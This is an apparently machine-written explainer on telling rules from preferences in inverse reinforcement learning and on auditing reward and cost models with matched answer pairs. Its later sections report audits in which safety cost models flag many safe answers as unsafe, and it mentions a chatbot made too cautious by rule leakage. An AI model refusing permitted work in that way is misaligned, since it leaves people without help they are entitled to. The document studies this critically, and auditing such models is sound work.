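Suppose a method treats a road as banned if nobody took it but it should carry at least 9.5% of trips. Under the assumed reward, one unused road should carry 8%, so the method treats it as allowed. If the road were worth 0.45 points more, it should carry 12%, and the method would treat it as banned. An analyst who doesn't know the road's value to within half a point shouldn't trust either result.

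An inferred rule can be false even if it stays the same when the assumed goal changes. Suppose a driver likes to drive at 30, and an analyst mistakenly infers a speed limit of 30 to explain it. The analyst would infer the same limit whether the driver's assumed preference was 45, 50 or 55.

It therefore helps to find how far the reward has to change before the rule disappears. If the analyst assumed a preferred speed of 50 miles an hour, the invented limit becomes unnecessary only when that falls to 30. Judging whether a driver could plausibly want to go 20 miles an hour slower than the analyst thought requires knowledge of drivers, which the test doesn't provide.

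### Plotting the goal against the rule

Bayesian methods assign a probability to every combination of goal and rule instead of returning a single answer. Plotting this distribution, the joint posterior, shows which errors tend to occur together.

*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with rewards only. An agent crossed a grid of nine cells to a corner where the journey ended. It may have gone there because the corner was rewarding, or because every other cell was unpleasant and the corner was the way out. Plotting the rewards of two cells against each other shows these rival explanations clearly, but plotting each cell's reward separately doesn't. Some pairs of rewards were very strongly correlated, and the distributions had sharp edges that a bell curve couldn't represent.

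For the van driver travelling at 30, whose preferred speed g and penalty λ are both unknown, the plot is a narrow ridge along the line g − λ = 30, and a long ridge like this is the warning sign that an attribution may be wrong.

The correlation coefficient can understate the problem. If b is a hard limit instead of a penalty, the plausible pairs form an L, with g = 30 and any higher b on one arm, and b = 30 and any higher g on the other. If the arms are equally long and all points are equally likely, the correlation is only −0.6. If the analyst's prior puts 95% of the probability on the arm where the limit binds (b = 30), the correlation weakens to −0.31, although both arms still fit the data equally well. An analyst should look at the plot as well as the coefficient, and redraw the plot with a different prior to see how much of the apparent certainty came from the data.

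### Planting a rule

In simulated data, the analyst knows the true parameter values. Wilson and Collins recommend choosing these values, simulating behaviour with them, fitting the model to that behaviour and comparing the estimates with the true values. If the true values were uncorrelated but the estimates are correlated, the parameters are trading off against each other.

In one illustration of the procedure, 1,000 simulated learners each chose 1,000 times between two slot machines. The two parameters were how fast the learner updated its estimates of the machines and how consistently it chose the better one. The parameter estimates were fairly accurate when the consistency parameter was between 1 and 10, but both parameters were harder to recover outside that range. An analyst should likewise test the method on simulated data containing rules of different strengths, because a method that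 finds a strong rule may miss one that barely affects behavior.

To test for wrong attributions, the analyst has to plant preferences as well as rules. Suppose the simulation contains 100 drivers who obey a limit of 30 and 100 who like driving at 30, and all of them drive at exactly 30. A method that explains everything by preference misclassifies all 100 rules as preferences but reports no false rules. A method that explains everything by rules finds all 100 limits but also reports 100 false ones. If the analyst had planted only rules, this second method would have appeared to make no errors.

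In published tests, researchers usually plant only rules for the method to recover and give it the reward. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) simulated a point moving to a goal past two restricted regions, with penalties of 10 and 100 for entering them. Their method learns from demonstrations that a person has sorted into good, bad and very bad. It estimates whether each feature is a constraint and how large its penalty is.

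The test is a good way to check whether a method can distinguish a serious rule from a minor one. But the method was given the reward for approaching the goal and the penalty for taking time, so the test couldn't show whether it would confuse a goal with a rule. The estimated label "constraint" doesn't distinguish a rule from a dislike either, because the model represents both as penalties.

Wilson and Collins stress that even a successful recovery is a best case, since the simulated people follow the model exactly and real people don't. A method that passes the test may therefore still fail on real data, though one that fails the test won't work on real data either. The analyst can make the test harder by simulating drivers who break the model's assumptions, such as drivers who make more mistakes when tired.

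### Raising the stakes

If these tests don't settle the question, the analyst needs to observe new behaviour. The most direct test is to make breaking the suspected rule more rewarding and see whether the person still keeps it.

Suppose an urgent parcel is worth an extra u points for each mile an hour of speed. The driver now maximises −½(x − g)² + ux, and without a limit would go at g + u. If u is 15, a driver who prefers 30 goes at 45. A driver who wants to go 50 but obeys a limit of 30 now wants to go 65 and stays at 30.

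A driver who wants to drive at 50 and faces a penalty of 20 for each mile an hour also goes at 45, since 50 + 15 − 20 = 45. The test therefore distinguishes a limit from a fixed price, but distinguishing a fixed price from a preference requires a change in the price.

A driver who stays at 30 might be avoiding a flat fine for any higher speed rather than treating the limit as absolute. If the driver prefers 50, the gain from ignoring the limit is ½(20 + u)² points, where u is the urgency. The gain is 200 on an ordinary day and 612.5 at an urgency of 15, so refusing to speed at that urgency shows only that the fine is more than 612.5. A fine of 1,000 would produce the same refusal, but the driver would break the limit once the urgency exceeded about 24.7.

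If a person refuses to break a rule for a gain of S, the penalty is greater than S. A penalty one point larger than the largest gain tested predicts the same choices as a ban, so no finite set of tests can distinguish a ban from a large enough penalty.

Noise weakens the conclusion a little. Under exponential choice, someone with a penalty of exactly S refuses a gain of S half the time, and someone with a smaller penalty refuses less often. Either would refuse five times in a row at most about 3% of the time, so five straight refusals are good evidence that the penalty is greater than S. A single violation is strong evidence against a ban, unless it was an accident or the rule has an exception for emergencies.

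This limit matters less if the rewards are bounded. Pandit and colleagues study training with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the threshold. If rewards lie between 0 and R, a penalty of R/ε per unit of excess cost keeps the excess below ε. With rewards up to 10, a penalty of 100 keeps it below 0.1. (Their Theorem 4.1 gives the same penalty for rewards between −R and R, but that range needs a penalty twice as large.) The large penalty can therefore serve as a ban for a robot that never faces higher stakes than those in the test. The analyst needs to find out how high the stakes will go when the robot is in use, and to test at least that far.

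The test also misleads if the rule changes along with the stakes, for example if the employer quietly suspends the speed limit for urgent parcels. Some tests would be wrong to run, such as offering a driver money to cross a weak bridge. The analyst can instead look for past occasions when the stakes happened to be high.

### Matched answers for reward and cost models

For a chatbot, changing one thing at a time means using pairs of answers that differ in only one respect. Separate reward and cost models need two sets of these pairs.

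| Pairs of answers | Reward model should | Cost model should | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally harmful, one more helpful | Prefer the more helpful one | Score both the same | The cost changes with helpfulness |
| Equally helpful, one more harmful | Score both the same | Give the more harmful one a higher cost | The reward changes with harm |

The second set also measures how much of the rule has leaked into the reward. If the learned reward is r − ac, as in the earlier derivation, equally helpful answers differ in reward only because of this leakage. Suppose one answer's true cost is 2 points higher and its learned reward is 1 point lower. Then a = 0.5, the amount that made the chatbot in the earlier example too cautious.

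A model that ignores harm should favour the safer answer in roughly 40 to 60 of 100 pairs. A count outside that range is a warning, but the analyst should also check the size of the difference, because a model could favour the safer answer every time by a negligible amount.

Published audits have mostly applied the method to style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate one of these features, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so that side effects of rewriting would appear in both. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

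The four reward models in the study disagreed with the majority of the people on 39.4% of pairs. They disagreed most on jargon and vagueness, more than half the time, and least on list formatting, about 15% of the time, because people liked lists too. Comparing models with people is important because a preference for lists isn't a mistake if people share it.

Part of the problem may have come from the training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time, and when only one used list formatting, they chose it 65.5% of the time. In the matched pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's preferences and +0.36 with the reward model's. Training can thus turn a modest pattern in the labels into a preference that people don't share. If annotators even slightly favour harmless answers when they judge helpfulness, a reward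 model could exaggerate that pattern too. Further training on pairs where the exaggerated answer was marked as worse reduced the disagreement only to 32.5%.

Other recent methods offer useful refinements:

- *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites only the preferred answer, to remove features such as formatting and tone, and measures both how far its lead changes and whether the preference flips.
- *RewardExplainer* (2026) adds a behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the scores move as expected both times, the evidence is stronger than from either change alone.
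- *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) pairs two answers with an unrelated question and trains the model to call them a tie. An auditor could use the same pairs as a test, because any large difference in score must come from something other than how well the answers fit the question.

In the closest published work to an audit of helpfulness and harm, Tanwar and Atanasova tested their specialised harmlessness reward models on helpfulness, and their helpfulness models on harmlessness. On two sets of ordinary instructions, the harmlessness models chose the better answer only 17.8% and 15.9% of the time. Models that ignored helpfulness would have chosen it about half the time, so the harmlessness models' scores depended strongly on something that goes with helpfulness. When the right response to a dangerous request was a refusal, the helpfulness models preferred it in only 0.2%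 of cases.

However, these answers weren't matched, so the better ones may also have been longer or more detailed, and the harmlessness models may have been reacting to that. Comparing better and worse answers of similar length and detail would show whether the models were reacting to quality.

Pandit and colleagues audited the cost model from Safe RLHF on 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF chatbot. The model marked 94 answers as safe, and human experts agreed on 86 of them. Pandit and colleagues' own cost model marked 786 as safe, and the experts agreed on 714. Safe RLHF's cost model must therefore have flagged as unsafe at least 628 answers that the experts considered safe. An auditor who checked only the share of "safe" verdicts that were correct would have missed this difference, because that share was almost the same for both models, 91.5% and 90.8%.

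People who judged the replies to XSTest's 450 prompts counted 221 correct answers and 179 correct refusals, while the verdicts of Safe RLHF's cost model gave 18 and 14. A model that flagged only detailed answers would have passed most of the refusals, so this one's verdicts may have been triggered by the topic or by particular words. The audit shows that the cost model was far too strict on these prompts, but not that helpfulness had influenced its verdicts. Pandit and colleagues also designed the competing model, so an independent repeat would be useful.

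Matched pairs won't reveal leakage if the people who match answers for helpfulness also mark harmful answers down, because the pairs will then contain the same leakage as the reward model, and the model will pass the test. Using different people for the matching and the training labels helps, as does asking the matchers factual questions, such as whether both answers contain the same steps. Matching is impossible for some requests, such as those for instructions for making a weapon, because the details that make an answer more helpful also make it more harmful.

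An average over all pairs can also hide opposite errors. A reward model that penalises harm in answers about drugs and rewards it in answers about fraud could look neutral overall, so the auditor should report the results for each topic separately.
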